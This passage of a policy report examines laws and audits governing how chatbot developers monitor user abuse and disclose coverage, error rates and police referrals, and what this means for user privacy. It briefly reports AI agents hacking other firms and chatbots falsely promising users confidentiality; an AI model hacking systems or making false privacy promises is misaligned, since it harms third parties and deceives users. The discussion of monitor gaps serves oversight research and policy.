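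Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists its powers to demand information, get access to models for testing, and require corrective measures. The Commission can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and have a model withdrawn from the market. It could use its power to demand information to ask a developer for the coverage of its biological classifiers on every platform, if it needed the figure to check compliance.

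The AI Office prefers to start with what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues", and it expects to hold more of them. These may well produce better information than a public report, but outsiders can't tell what a company disclosed in them. The Commission can also make a company's promises binding if the company offers them during a formal dialogue about a systemic risk, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* If a company promised to supply regular figures on a monitor, the Commission could make that a legal duty without new legislation.

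The first dispute over these powers concerns AI agents rather than users. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission's response to incidents at AI companies in which agents had hacked other firms. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies, and that formal investigations could open that month. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). A narrow reading could leave some of a developer's internal activity outside the AI Office's authority, but it would matter less for the monitoring of products already on sale.

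Other parts of the Act add little on monitoring. A ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual content applies from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The ban gives developers another reason to look for users generating this material, but it doesn't require them to publish how much they find.

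### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act regulates online intermediaries, such as social networks and search engines, and has stricter rules for "very large" ones, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, after OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users of its search feature. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives an average of about 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September, more than four times the threshold.

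The stricter rules don't yet apply in December 2026. PPC Land gives the end of the month as the deadline, while Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) says the companies must comply by January 2027. Until then, OpenAI has only its existing general duties.

The most important of these for monitoring is a public report, at least once a year, on content moderation. A company must count the actions it took on its own initiative, broken down by type of violation, detection method, and restriction imposed. The report must also cover the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools. That requirement is loosely worded, and OpenAI responded to it for 2024 by reporting its 42% improvement. The Act doesn't require companies to report what share of traffic the tools scanned.

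It is also somewhat unclear which tools the report must cover. The Act defines content moderation as dealing with material that users provide. A user's prompt easily fits this definition, but the model's answer fits less well. A developer could argue that the report need not cover a classifier that screens only answers, even though that classifier might be the main protection against a dangerous request.

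Once the stricter rules apply, OpenAI will have to report twice a year, assess the systemic risks of its service, and pay for an independent audit every year. It will also have to publish its risk assessments and audit reports. It may remove confidential information from the public versions, and anything that would create serious security weaknesses, undermine public security or harm users. The Commission and the national regulator still receive the complete reports, with the reasons for each removal. This is much better than letting a company decide alone what is too sensitive, because the regulators can compare the two versions.

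The Act requires very large platforms to break down their accuracy figures by each official language of the EU, but it doesn't require this of search engines. OpenAI will therefore have no specific duty to disclose whether its monitors work worse in, say, Maltese.

The designation also may not cover everything people do with ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that the Commission treats it as a "hybrid service" because people can chat without searching the web, and that the Commission's decision doesn't seem to separate the two functions. They think OpenAI may have to assess the chat function as a "related system" of the search engine. If that argument fails, the strictest rules would cover someone who asks ChatGPT to find an article, but possibly not the hypothetical user who asks it about his former manager.

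Researchers will gain two rights to access data. Anyone who meets certain conditions may study data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, although this is of little use for studying private chats. Vetted researchers may request other data to study systemic risks in the EU and whether OpenAI's measures against them are adequate. They could reasonably ask for a classifier's test results. OpenAI could ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security, so the value of the second right depends partly on how regulators handle the first objections.

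### The United States

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, deals with catastrophic risk. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. With each new model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of these risks.

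A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

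SB 53 punishes a company more readily for lying about its monitoring than for never checking it. Accidentally switching off a filter isn't a critical safety incident unless serious consequences follow. The law forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. Anthropic published its mistaken February assessment before it knew about the gap, so the exception would probably protect the company.

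New York's RAISE Act is similar but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. As amended, it will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. Neither state requires a developer to publish how often its monitors miss attempts to build a weapon.

California's SB 243 covers "companion chatbots", systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts customer service bots but probably covers general chatbots such as ChatGPT, though a company might dispute that. Since January 2026, operators have had to maintain and publish a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to a crisis service.

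From 1 July 2027, these operators must also send California's Office of Suicide Prevention a yearly count of crisis referrals and their protocols for detecting suicidal thoughts. The office will publish data from the reports, which must not contain personal information. These counts will be as hard to interpret as ban counts, because SB 243 requires operators to use "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts but doesn't require them to report how many people in danger those methods miss.

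The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can demand far more detail than these statutes make public. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they run their companion chatbots, including how they monitor and enforce compliance with their own rules. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that a newer investigation sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later in October, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

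Material that companies hand over in such an investigation generally stays confidential unless the investigation leads to a case. The FTC's power over deceptive practices is still useful because it covers voluntary claims. For example, a developer that advertised human review of every flag could face action if its staff read only one in ten. But that risk also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep public descriptions vague.

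Congress had passed no general AI safety law by early December 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would make developers submit advanced models to a federal testing programme. Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026. Under that draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part. If the final version displaced SB 53 without matching its rules on redaction, the public could get less information than it does now.

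### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada has proposed the most specific rules on police referrals, but they are not yet law. The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. On 5 December a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

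The first-reading text of Canada's *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) covers chatbots that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship and are available to the public on a website or app. To be covered, a chatbot must also either have a minimum number of users, which regulations will set, or pose a significant risk of harm. ChatGPT and Claude.ai would probably qualify, but a business customer's private use of a programming interface probably would not.

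The bill would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation at once if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously hurt someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a person. In practice, operators would have to scan conversations as they happen. Yet the bill also states that it does not require operators to search proactively for harmful content, such as material that incites terrorism. A company could therefore comply while looking much less carefully for other abuse than for personal crises.

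The interruption rule makes false positives especially important. Suppose Canadians have 10 million harmless conversations a day with a chatbot, and its crisis detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them. The chatbot would interrupt 10,000 of these conversations daily, including some with people writing crime fiction. The bill would not specifically require the operator to count these mistaken interruptions.

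The bill would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, which would have to issue guidelines on when an operator "should" notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The test would be reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. That threshold is lower than OpenAI's "imminent and credible risk", and the account that OpenAI banned in June 2025 might well have met it. But the bill imposes no general duty to report.

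Each operator would have to submit a digital safety plan to the Commission and publish a version of it. The plan would describe the operator's risks and safeguards, its assessment of how well the safeguards work, and the indicators it used. It would also include the operator's criteria for going to the police, "if any", how many times it did so, and which agencies it notified. If this had been law in 2025, Canadians could have read something about OpenAI's referral rule before the shooting. However, a company could satisfy the wording with a vague description.

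The public version must leave out the circumstances of each police notification and anything else about it that could harm an investigation. Operators may also leave out trade secrets and technical information they treat as confidential. Leaving out details of police notifications is sensible, for the same reason that banks keep individual reports secret. The exclusion for confidential information is much broader, since an operator could call its error rates confidential technical information and give them only to the regulator.

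The bill would require less of chatbot operators than of social media companies on the subjects that matter for monitoring. Social media companies would have to report how much harmful content they moderated, how much would have been accessible without moderation, and how quickly they acted. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) lists moderation volumes among the contents of every plan, but the bill requires them only from social media companies, as Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026) correctly shows. Chatbot operators would count "flags", but in the bill this word means user complaints, not automated signals.

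Research organisations could apply for accreditation and then ask the Commission to order access to an operator's data. They could request only data listed in an inventory of what the operator used to prepare its plan, and the inventory excludes users' conversations with the chatbot. This protects users, but it would also prevent researchers from checking a monitor against the chats it had scanned. If the operator had never measured the monitor's recall, the inventory would contain no recall figures to request.

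Operators that break the rules could face penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, and fines of up to C$20 million or 5% for the most serious offences. According to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, the Commission would also audit companies for compliance. It might eventually obtain the missing figures this way if it looked for them.

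### What critics say the bill omits

Much of the debate in Parliament has been about the bill's ban on social media accounts for children under 16, but some criticisms of the bill apply to monitoring. The blogger arcanistzed points out in *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem* that the bill tells chatbot operators to take "adequate" measures without explaining what is adequate. For social media, by contrast, the Commission must consider how effective the measures are, how large the company is and whether the measures discriminate. The blogger proposes similar factors for chatbots, including the risk of wrongly restricting or interrupting harmless conversations. That amendment would give the Commission a good reason to ask for false positive rates. The bill already tells the Commission to consider mistakes when it judges how social media companies label AI-generated images, so the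 amendment would not be a radical change.

Other critics worry that the bill would produce too much monitoring. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear duties and large penalties would push companies to watch more conversations and pass more of them to the police. The bill is less alarming than this suggests, since it doesn't require referrals to the police. But an operator that had to publish its referral count might fear that a low number would look careless. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research centre, objects to building chatbot law around mandatory reporting, because reporting starts only when harm is close. It would put more weight on how companies design their products and assess risks beforehand.

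In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, an account of the parliamentary debate, law professor Geist (2026) criticises the government for leaving dozens of key issues to later regulations. He also quotes an opposition member as saying that, by the government's own estimates, the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to begin work. MediaPolicy.ca reports that Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary asked at the committee hearings for the bill to state expressly that safety plans must cover content moderation processes. A digital rights group asked for a more independent regulator and for safety plans that also protect users' rights (Schuler, *OpenMedia to CHPC*).

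The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) quotes Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded an AI safety organisation, calling the bill "an important first step" if the government implements it well. Most of the important choices about monitoring would come later. The bill allows regulations to add "any other information" to a chatbot's safety plan, so the government could require the plan to include monitoring coverage and error rates without returning to Parliament.

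### Britain and Australia

Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots only if they fit categories that Parliament designed for other services. In an open letter in November 2024, the regulator Ofcom said the Act covers chatbots that let users share content with one another, that search several websites or databases, or that provide pornography. A chatbot that only talks privately to one user could fall outside it. This gap limited Ofcom in January 2026, when it began investigating the social network X over sexualised images made with Grok but said it could not investigate the making of such images on the stand-alone Grok service. The following month, the government announced that it would bring all chatbot providers under the Act's duties on illegal content.

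Services that the Act covers must explain in their terms what kind of proactive technology they use to meet those duties, when they use it and how it works. This duty to describe a monitor has been in force since March 2025, but it does not require services to say how well the technology works. Ofcom can require a separate transparency report each year from the largest services it has placed on a special register, and can ask them how common illegal content is.

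Australia relies less on standard reports. Its online safety regulator, eSafety, can send a company a legal notice with specific questions and publish a summary of the answers. In October 2025 it used these notices to ask four providers of companion chatbots, including Character.AI, how they protect children from sexual conversations and encouragement of self-harm. A company that doesn't answer can be fined up to A$825,000 a day.

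In March 2025 eSafety published answers to an earlier notice, in which Google disclosed 258 user reports of suspected terrorist material made with its Gemini model and 86 of suspected AI-generated child abuse material. Google also said it used hash-matching to find child abuse material made with Gemini, but not to find terrorist material. eSafety learned of this gap in coverage by asking a direct question under an existing law. It might have done better to let Google close the gap before publishing it.

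### Which kinds of abuse fall between these laws?

The laws on catastrophic risk cover the most powerful models in every product, but they address weapons, major cyberattacks and disasters of similar size. The content and child-safety laws address more common harms, but they mostly apply to services that the public can use directly. An ordinary fraudster using a programming interface (API) may fall outside both, because his victims lose far less than $1 billion and he isn't using a companion chatbot or a search engine. OpenAI's threat reports suggest that such fraudsters exist, since the romance scam described earlier involved an API customer.

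None of these laws expressly requires cross-conversation detection, and a company could meet the EU's reporting rules with accuracy figures for single messages alone.

Regulators in the EU, the US and Australia can still demand some of the missing figures now, through an investigation or a formal notice. But each regulator has to know what to ask for and has to ask every company separately. If a regulator had asked Anthropic in 2025 whether its biological classifiers covered all its users, without also asking for the counts from each platform, Anthropic might have confidently and mistakenly said yes.

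| Law or inquiry | Who is covered | What it reveals about monitoring, and to whom | What may stay private | Coverage or error rates? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and safety code | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Risks, safeguards and serious incidents, to the AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Details that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information | No fixed figures, but the AI Office can ask | In force; Commission can enforce since August 2026 |
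| EU Digital Services Act, general rules | Online intermediaries, including ChatGPT search and parts of Claude.ai | Moderation counts and automated tools, to the public | Personal data | Accuracy and possible error rate, undefined; no coverage | In force |
| EU Digital Services Act, very large services | Designated services, including ChatGPT | Risk assessments and audits, to the public; further data to vetted researchers | Confidential or security-sensitive parts, which regulators still see | As above; breakdown by language for platforms only | ChatGPT designated; duties start around the new year |
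| California SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | Risk framework and model reports, to the public; incidents, to the state | Trade secrets and security details, with an explanation | No | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety framework, to the public; incidents, to the state | Sensitive details | No | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Crisis protocol, to the public; yearly referral counts, to the state, which publishes data | Users' personal information | No | In force; yearly reports start July 2027 |
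| US FTC investigation | Anthropic, OpenAI and others | Documents and testimony, to the FTC | Generally everything, unless a case follows | Only if the FTC asks | Under way |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | AI developers | Focuses on evaluating models | Not settled | None reported | Draft under revision |
| Canada's Bill C-34 | Large or high-risk public chatbots, among others | Safety plan with police-referral criteria and counts, to the regulator and the public | Circumstances of referrals; trade secrets; confidential technical information | Not specified; regulations could add them | In committee |
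| UK Online Safety Act | Chatbots with user sharing, search or pornography | Description of proactive technology, to users; further reports from the largest services | Depends on Ofcom's request | No fixed figures, but Ofcom can ask some services | In force; wider chatbot duties announced in February 2026 |
| Australian transparency notices | Online services that receive a notice, including companion chatbots | Answers to specific questions, to eSafety, which may publish a summary | Whatever eSafety leaves out of its summary | Only if eSafety asks | In force |

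## What would disclosure duties mean for the privacy of ordinary users?

Ordinary users would lose little privacy if disclosure duties required companies to publish test results and totals, including totals for their own mistakes. They could lose much more if the published figures gave companies a reason to flag and report as many people as possible. Users would also benefit from clearer notice of monitoring, because many seem not to know that anyone may read what they type.

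### What companies tell users now

OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's answers, as Cox reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026). Their job is to improve the model, for example by making it flatter users less, rather than to look for abuse. They can see whole conversations but not usernames. However, a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user can appear above the prompt, and it sometimes shows where the person may live (Constantin, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). OpenAI uses software to remove personal details before contractors see the conversations, but concedes that the software can miss uncommon identifiers.

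Reporters asked OpenAI where it had told users about this, and the company answered only after publication, by pointing to a help page. OpenAI's page about consumer data says its staff or outside service providers may read chats to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support, handle legal matters, or improve its models. So the company does give notice, though in a place where few people would look. The list of service providers in OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) includes hosting companies, payment processors and "support and safety services", but not people who read conversations.

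Users can opt out of having their chats used to improve the models but not out of review for abuse, so someone who changes the setting may wrongly conclude that nobody will read their chats. OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days, unless it needs them for security or legal reasons or has already separated them from the user's account and removed identifying details. It may also keep temporary chats for up to 30 days for safety, ten times as long as Google does.

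Other companies use human readers too. Anthropic told reporters that people read chats from users who turn on the relevant setting, and Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. Meta told Fortune (2025) that contractors on some personalisation projects may see certain personal information. In a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users by Tran, Lu and colleagues, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for email. Yet nearly half had discussed health topics with a chatbot. Two ChatGPT users have since filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of misleading people about outside review, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

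European law requires companies to tell people who will receive their data. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) concerned an EU agency that collected comments from the former shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. The agency replaced identifying details with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte without telling the writers. The Court held that the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, and depends on whether that organisation can identify them. It disagreed with a lower court, which had thought it mattered whether Deloitte could identify the writers.

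The case concerned rules for EU bodies, but the law firm Clifford Chance (2025) points out that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which binds companies, imposes the same transparency duties. OpenAI therefore can't justify silence by saying that its contractors don't see usernames. The GDPR does let a company name categories of recipients instead of each firm, and the judges didn't decide how prominent or specific a notice has to be, so Constantin goes a little too far in writing that the ruling settled "the part that matters". It is still arguable whether a reference to "trusted service providers" on a help page is enough.

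### A chatbot that promised confidentiality

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Later that month, the US Justice Department's bankruptcy office told the court that when users asked if their conversations were private, the chatbot described itself as "a safe, confidential space" and promised to share nothing without permission (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). But Character.AI's privacy policy, which the office called "ambiguous", allowed it to transfer personal information if the company was sold. Character.AI had updated the policy in July, while looking for a buyer.

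Chatbots have promised users confidentiality more than once. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a character posing as a therapist, which promised testers that anything they shared would stay "just between you and me". A language model can produce such a promise without anyone at the company having written it, but users have no reason to know that. A developer could test for the problem by asking its chatbot about privacy and comparing the answers with its policy.

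Character.AI argues its policy already permits the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). At the end of October, the judge only encouraged the company to consider a privacy ombudsman. The court has since ordered one to review any sale of user data, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general that appears in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

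The company had meanwhile chosen a lead bidder, which offered $10 million for the platform and the chats of more than 21 million US accounts, about 2.1 million of them registered to minors. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reported that the sale would include the company's internal risk scores for users it had flagged, and that the agreement did not restrict how the buyer could use the data. Forty-two attorneys general objected. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Smalley that the old privacy policy would bind a buyer until users agreed to a new one, but that some might agree in return for incentives.

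The risk scores are the part of this sale most relevant to monitoring. If a company can sell them, a crime novelist who was wrongly flagged may still be flagged after that company closes. OpenAI's European policy also allows it to transfer personal data to a successor in a bankruptcy, and to keep data on banned accounts after a user asks for deletion. Any rule that led developers to store more data about their users would increase the amount a future owner could buy.

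### Would disclosure lead to more surveillance?

A company that has to publish how much abuse it catches has a reason to catch more. It could lower its thresholds for flagging abuse, keep conversations longer, and report doubtful cases to the police to avoid blame later.

If a company publishes only its monitor's recall, the monitor can seem to have improved even when it wrongly flags many more harmless conversations. The monitor in the earlier worked example scanned 100 million conversations a day, caught 900 of the 1,000 abusive ones, and wrongly flagged about 100,000 others. Suppose the company lowers the threshold for flagging, which raises recall from 90% to 95% and the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. The monitor now catches 50 more abusive conversations a day and wrongly flags about 400,000 more harmless ones, or about 8,000 for each additional abusive conversation caught.

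The chance of a wrong flag also builds up over time for each user. Someone who has 500 harmless conversations a year, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, has a chance of at least one wrong flag of

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

or 39%. At a rate of 0.5%, the chance is about 92%. This calculation assumes that errors fall at random. In practice they would probably fall repeatedly on people such as novelists, or nurses who ask about overdoses, while many other users would never have one.

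Banking shows the risk of defensive reporting. An American bank can be penalised for failing to report a suspicious transaction, but the law generally protects it from being sued over a mistaken report, so it has a strong reason to report when in doubt. The economist Előd Takáts modelled this problem in 2011 and called it "crying wolf". In his model, if the fines for missed cases are too high, banks file so many reports that investigators struggle to pick out the important ones. He suggested lower fines and a fee for each report.

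Laws that set deadlines for removing posts create a similar incentive. Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which applied in full from 2018, gave large social networks 24 hours to remove obviously illegal posts after a complaint, with fines of up to €50 million. Critics predicted that the networks would delete lawful posts to be safe. The evidence is mixed. The largest platforms initially reported rejecting most complaints, so they evidently weren't deleting every post that drew a complaint, but rejection rates don't show how many of the deleted posts were lawful. In 2020 France's Constitutional Council struck down a similar 24-hour rule before it took effect, partly because it would encourage platforms to remove lawful material.

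These laws punish a company for the wrong decision about a particular customer or post, which a duty to publish statistics would not do. Under such a duty, a developer that missed one attacker would owe no fine for the miss, and its published recall would barely change. It might still face pressure from journalists and politicians, which could be intense after a shooting. Regulators can enforce honest reporting without punishing individual mistakes. In 2019 German authorities fined Facebook €2 million for giving an incomplete count of complaints in its report under the Act.

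The objection has not yet been tested directly on AI developers, because none of the main laws requires them to publish coverage or recall. The banking example suggests that the danger would be greatest if companies had to publish these figures and were also penalized for each person they failed to report.

### When may a company go to the police?

US and Canadian privacy laws allow companies to report users to the police in an emergency but don't require it. Van Dort explains in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that the US Stored Communications Act generally forbids communications providers from giving customers' data to the government. It makes an exception if a provider believes in good faith that an emergency "involving danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay. Congress passed the Act in 1986, and how it applies to chatbots is somewhat debatable.

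Canada's private-sector privacy law has a similar exception, but it requires the organisation to inform the person concerned in writing without delay, whereas bank reports are kept secret. A company that suspects a crime may be able to rely on a different exception that doesn't require it to inform the person.

These laws left the decision about the Tumbler Ridge account to OpenAI. The company's European privacy policy allows it, subject to the law, to share personal data with authorities or "industry peers" if it decides that someone has broken its rules. OpenAI's stated test for police referrals is much narrower, so users who read only the privacy policy won't learn what the company usually does.

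Van Dort wants to require companies to report serious threats to a tipline, where independent experts would decide whether to tell the police. She notes that the EU's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to inform the authorities of serious threats to life or safety. That duty applies to hosting services, and it isn't obvious that ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a search engine, counts as a hosting service for private chats.

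Experts might well make better decisions than a company's own staff, and they could apply one standard to every developer. But developers would send many more conversations outside the company. In the earlier hypothetical example, a developer banned 5,000 accounts for violent content, considered reporting 400 and reported 20. Under Van Dort's scheme, it might have to send the tipline all 400 cases, or even all 5,000. People outside the company would have read these users' chats, even though most of the users would never hear from the police.

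Others want companies to explain their standards without lowering the threshold for reporting users. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Michael Geist, the law professor who later criticised Bill C-34, compares mandatory reports about chatbot users to making Google monitor and report on people's emails. He thought OpenAI's high threshold "sounds quite reasonable" from what he had heard of it, but he objected that a minister had to summon executives to learn the company's policies. He would support a law requiring transparency, or a national standard, if companies refused to explain themselves or their standards failed Canadians.

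Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, told BetaKit that police lack the expertise to evaluate much of what people, including those with mental health problems, tell chatbots. OpenAI warned that "overenforcement" could distress young people and their families. These are good reasons to hesitate before lowering the threshold for referring conversations to police, but they don't justify keeping it vague. Publishing the general standard would not send more conversations to the police, and it would let people who think the threshold is too high or too low argue about the same rule.

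### Services that the provider cannot read

Some services limit what the provider can see, but companies use words such as "private" and "encrypted" for quite different arrangements.

Zero retention, which OpenAI offers to some API customers, still lets a classifier score each message as it arrives, but nobody can review the conversation later. If Anthropic had discarded its contractors' chats, it could not have searched eleven months of them for biological misuse after finding that its filters were off.

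With encrypted storage, the service saves chats in a form that only the user's key can unlock. The model still needs readable text to answer, because running a large language model on encrypted text is far too slow with current methods. The provider can therefore scan each message before encrypting it, though a user who sees the word "encrypted" might reasonably assume that it can't.

Sealed processing goes further. The user's device encrypts a message, and the service decrypts it only inside a protected part of a processor, whose memory the provider's staff can't read. Before sending anything, the device checks a digital fingerprint of the software running there, a check called remote attestation. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, works roughly like this.

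A classifier can run inside the sealed area too. It might block a request, or send the provider a short signal containing an account number and a category of abuse. The provider would still know how much an account used the service, when, and who paid. But to detect abuse across conversations, the sealed system would have to keep some memory of earlier ones.

The main drawback is that no employee can open a flagged chat to see whether the flag was right, so the provider can't easily measure precision. A user who appeals a ban could send in the conversation, but people with something to hide would rarely do so. Recall is easier to estimate because testers can plant abusive conversations they wrote themselves and count how many are flagged.

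Remote attestation could also let an outsider confirm that every message went through software containing a certain classifier, which nobody can confirm for an ordinary chatbot. Someone would first have to inspect that software. Because publishing the classifier would help people evade it, an auditor could inspect the software in confidence and publish only the fingerprint of the approved version.

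An honest notice for a sealed service would tell users whether software scans their messages, what information can leave the sealed area, who receives it and how long they keep it. "Nobody can read your chats" might be true of a service that reports its users' accounts to investigators, but it would mislead most people. The notice should also state what the provider can't find out, such as how many of its flags are mistakes. If a service does no scanning, saying so may attract some abusers. The risk is smaller if the company already advertises a design that makes scanning impossible, because abusers can already work that out.

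### Disclosure without a duty to detect

A law can require a company to describe its monitoring without requiring it to monitor, and could accept a truthful answer that a service scans nothing. The US law on child sexual abuse material makes a similar distinction. It requires providers to report but not to search, though Van Dort notes that the largest providers can still be fined up to $850,000 for failing to report. Canada's Bill C-34 also combines public safety plans with a statement that operators need not search proactively for harmful content.

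A duty to report whatever a company finds may encourage it to look less, as de Mello Barreto warned. Publishing how much user activity the company monitors would reveal such a cutback but not prevent it.

Companies could also publish how many harmless conversations they flag, how many conversations people read, and how many users they report to the police. The company that lowered its threshold would then have to disclose 400,000 more wrong flags a day alongside its 50 extra successes. Publishing these figures would reduce the incentive to over-monitor but not remove it, because readers might still care more about a missed attacker than about strangers whose chats a reviewer opened by mistake.

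Some disclosure duties would require people to read more private conversations. Measuring fairly common abuse takes a random sample of about 9,500 conversations. That is a small intrusion on a service with 100 million conversations a day, especially if the company removes names before anyone reads the sample and deletes the text after labelling. The rarest abuse would require a sample of millions, so a regulator that insisted on an exact figure would be ordering a large search of innocent people's chats. Planted tests would avoid this because they don't involve reading users' conversations.

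## Can confidential audits replace public disclosure?

Confidential audits can replace public disclosure of details that would help abusers, such as exact thresholds, but they are a poor substitute for published error rates. In such an audit, a developer shows an independent auditor its thresholds, logs and test results in confidence. The auditor runs its own tests and publishes a conclusion, which lets the public know whether the monitoring works as the developer describes while giving abusers little help in evading it.

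Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends a similar arrangement for the risks of its models, on the grounds that some safety information would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. But readers of an audit have to trust an auditor whose evidence they mostly can't see. How much they should trust the auditor depends on what it tested, who chose it, and what the company could remove from the audit report.

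### One audit from start to finish

Suppose an auditor examines a chatbot company's classifier for biological weapons. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends basing such work on the developer's own safety claims, which the evaluator tries to verify or disprove. The company claims that the classifier scans 99% of exchanges, that it catches at least 90% of attempts to get help with a weapon, and that a person reads every serious flag within 24 hours. The company and the auditor agree on the wording of each claim, the period it covers, and the auditor's right to publish its conclusion even if the company dislikes it.

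The auditor first checks how many of the exchanges with the company's models the classifier scored. The company's product list and billing records may both be incomplete, the latter because contractors don't pay. The auditor therefore starts with the logs of the servers that run the models, because every answer comes from those servers. The servers handled 10.133 billion exchanges, and the classifier scored 9.9 billion. Known exemptions account for 100 million of the difference, which leaves 133 million unexplained.

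To find out where those came from, the auditor picks 300 server records at random and looks for the matching classifier scores. The unexplained exchanges make up about 1.3% of the total, so the chance that the sample contains at least one is

1 − 0.987³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

or 98%. A single record is enough to lead the auditor to a contractor platform that nobody was monitoring.

Testers then open accounts in the ordinary way and run 300 abusive conversations, some in languages other than English and some spread over several accounts. They add harmless conversations that look alarming, such as a thriller writer's research. The reviewers don't know which accounts belong to testers. One of the company's lawyers holds a sealed list of those accounts and checks it before any referral to the police, so that officers don't go to a tester's home.

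The monitor flags 255 of the 300 abusive conversations, or 85%. The margin of error is about four percentage points, so the result is hard to reconcile with the claimed 90%. The testers know when they sent each conversation, so they can also time the response. Half the flags reach a reviewer within six hours, but a tenth take more than three days, so the claim about speed also fails.

The planted cases can't show how reviewers treat real users, so the auditor also reads a random sample of past flags, including ones reviewers dismissed, and decides each case without seeing the original decision. The auditor's staff do this on the company's premises, with names removed, and take no text away.

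Finally, the company reads a draft, corrects factual errors and asks for redactions. The published opinion states that the company failed to monitor one group of users, that recall on the auditor's tests was 85%, and that some flags waited for days. It leaves out the platform's name until the company has closed the gap. A regulator or a committee of the company's board receives the full report.

A reader would learn far more from the auditor's opinion than from Anthropic's count of 11.4 million bans. But if the auditor published only that the monitoring was "adequate", the public couldn't tell whether recall was 85% or 40%.

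### Who appoints the auditor, and who has to listen?

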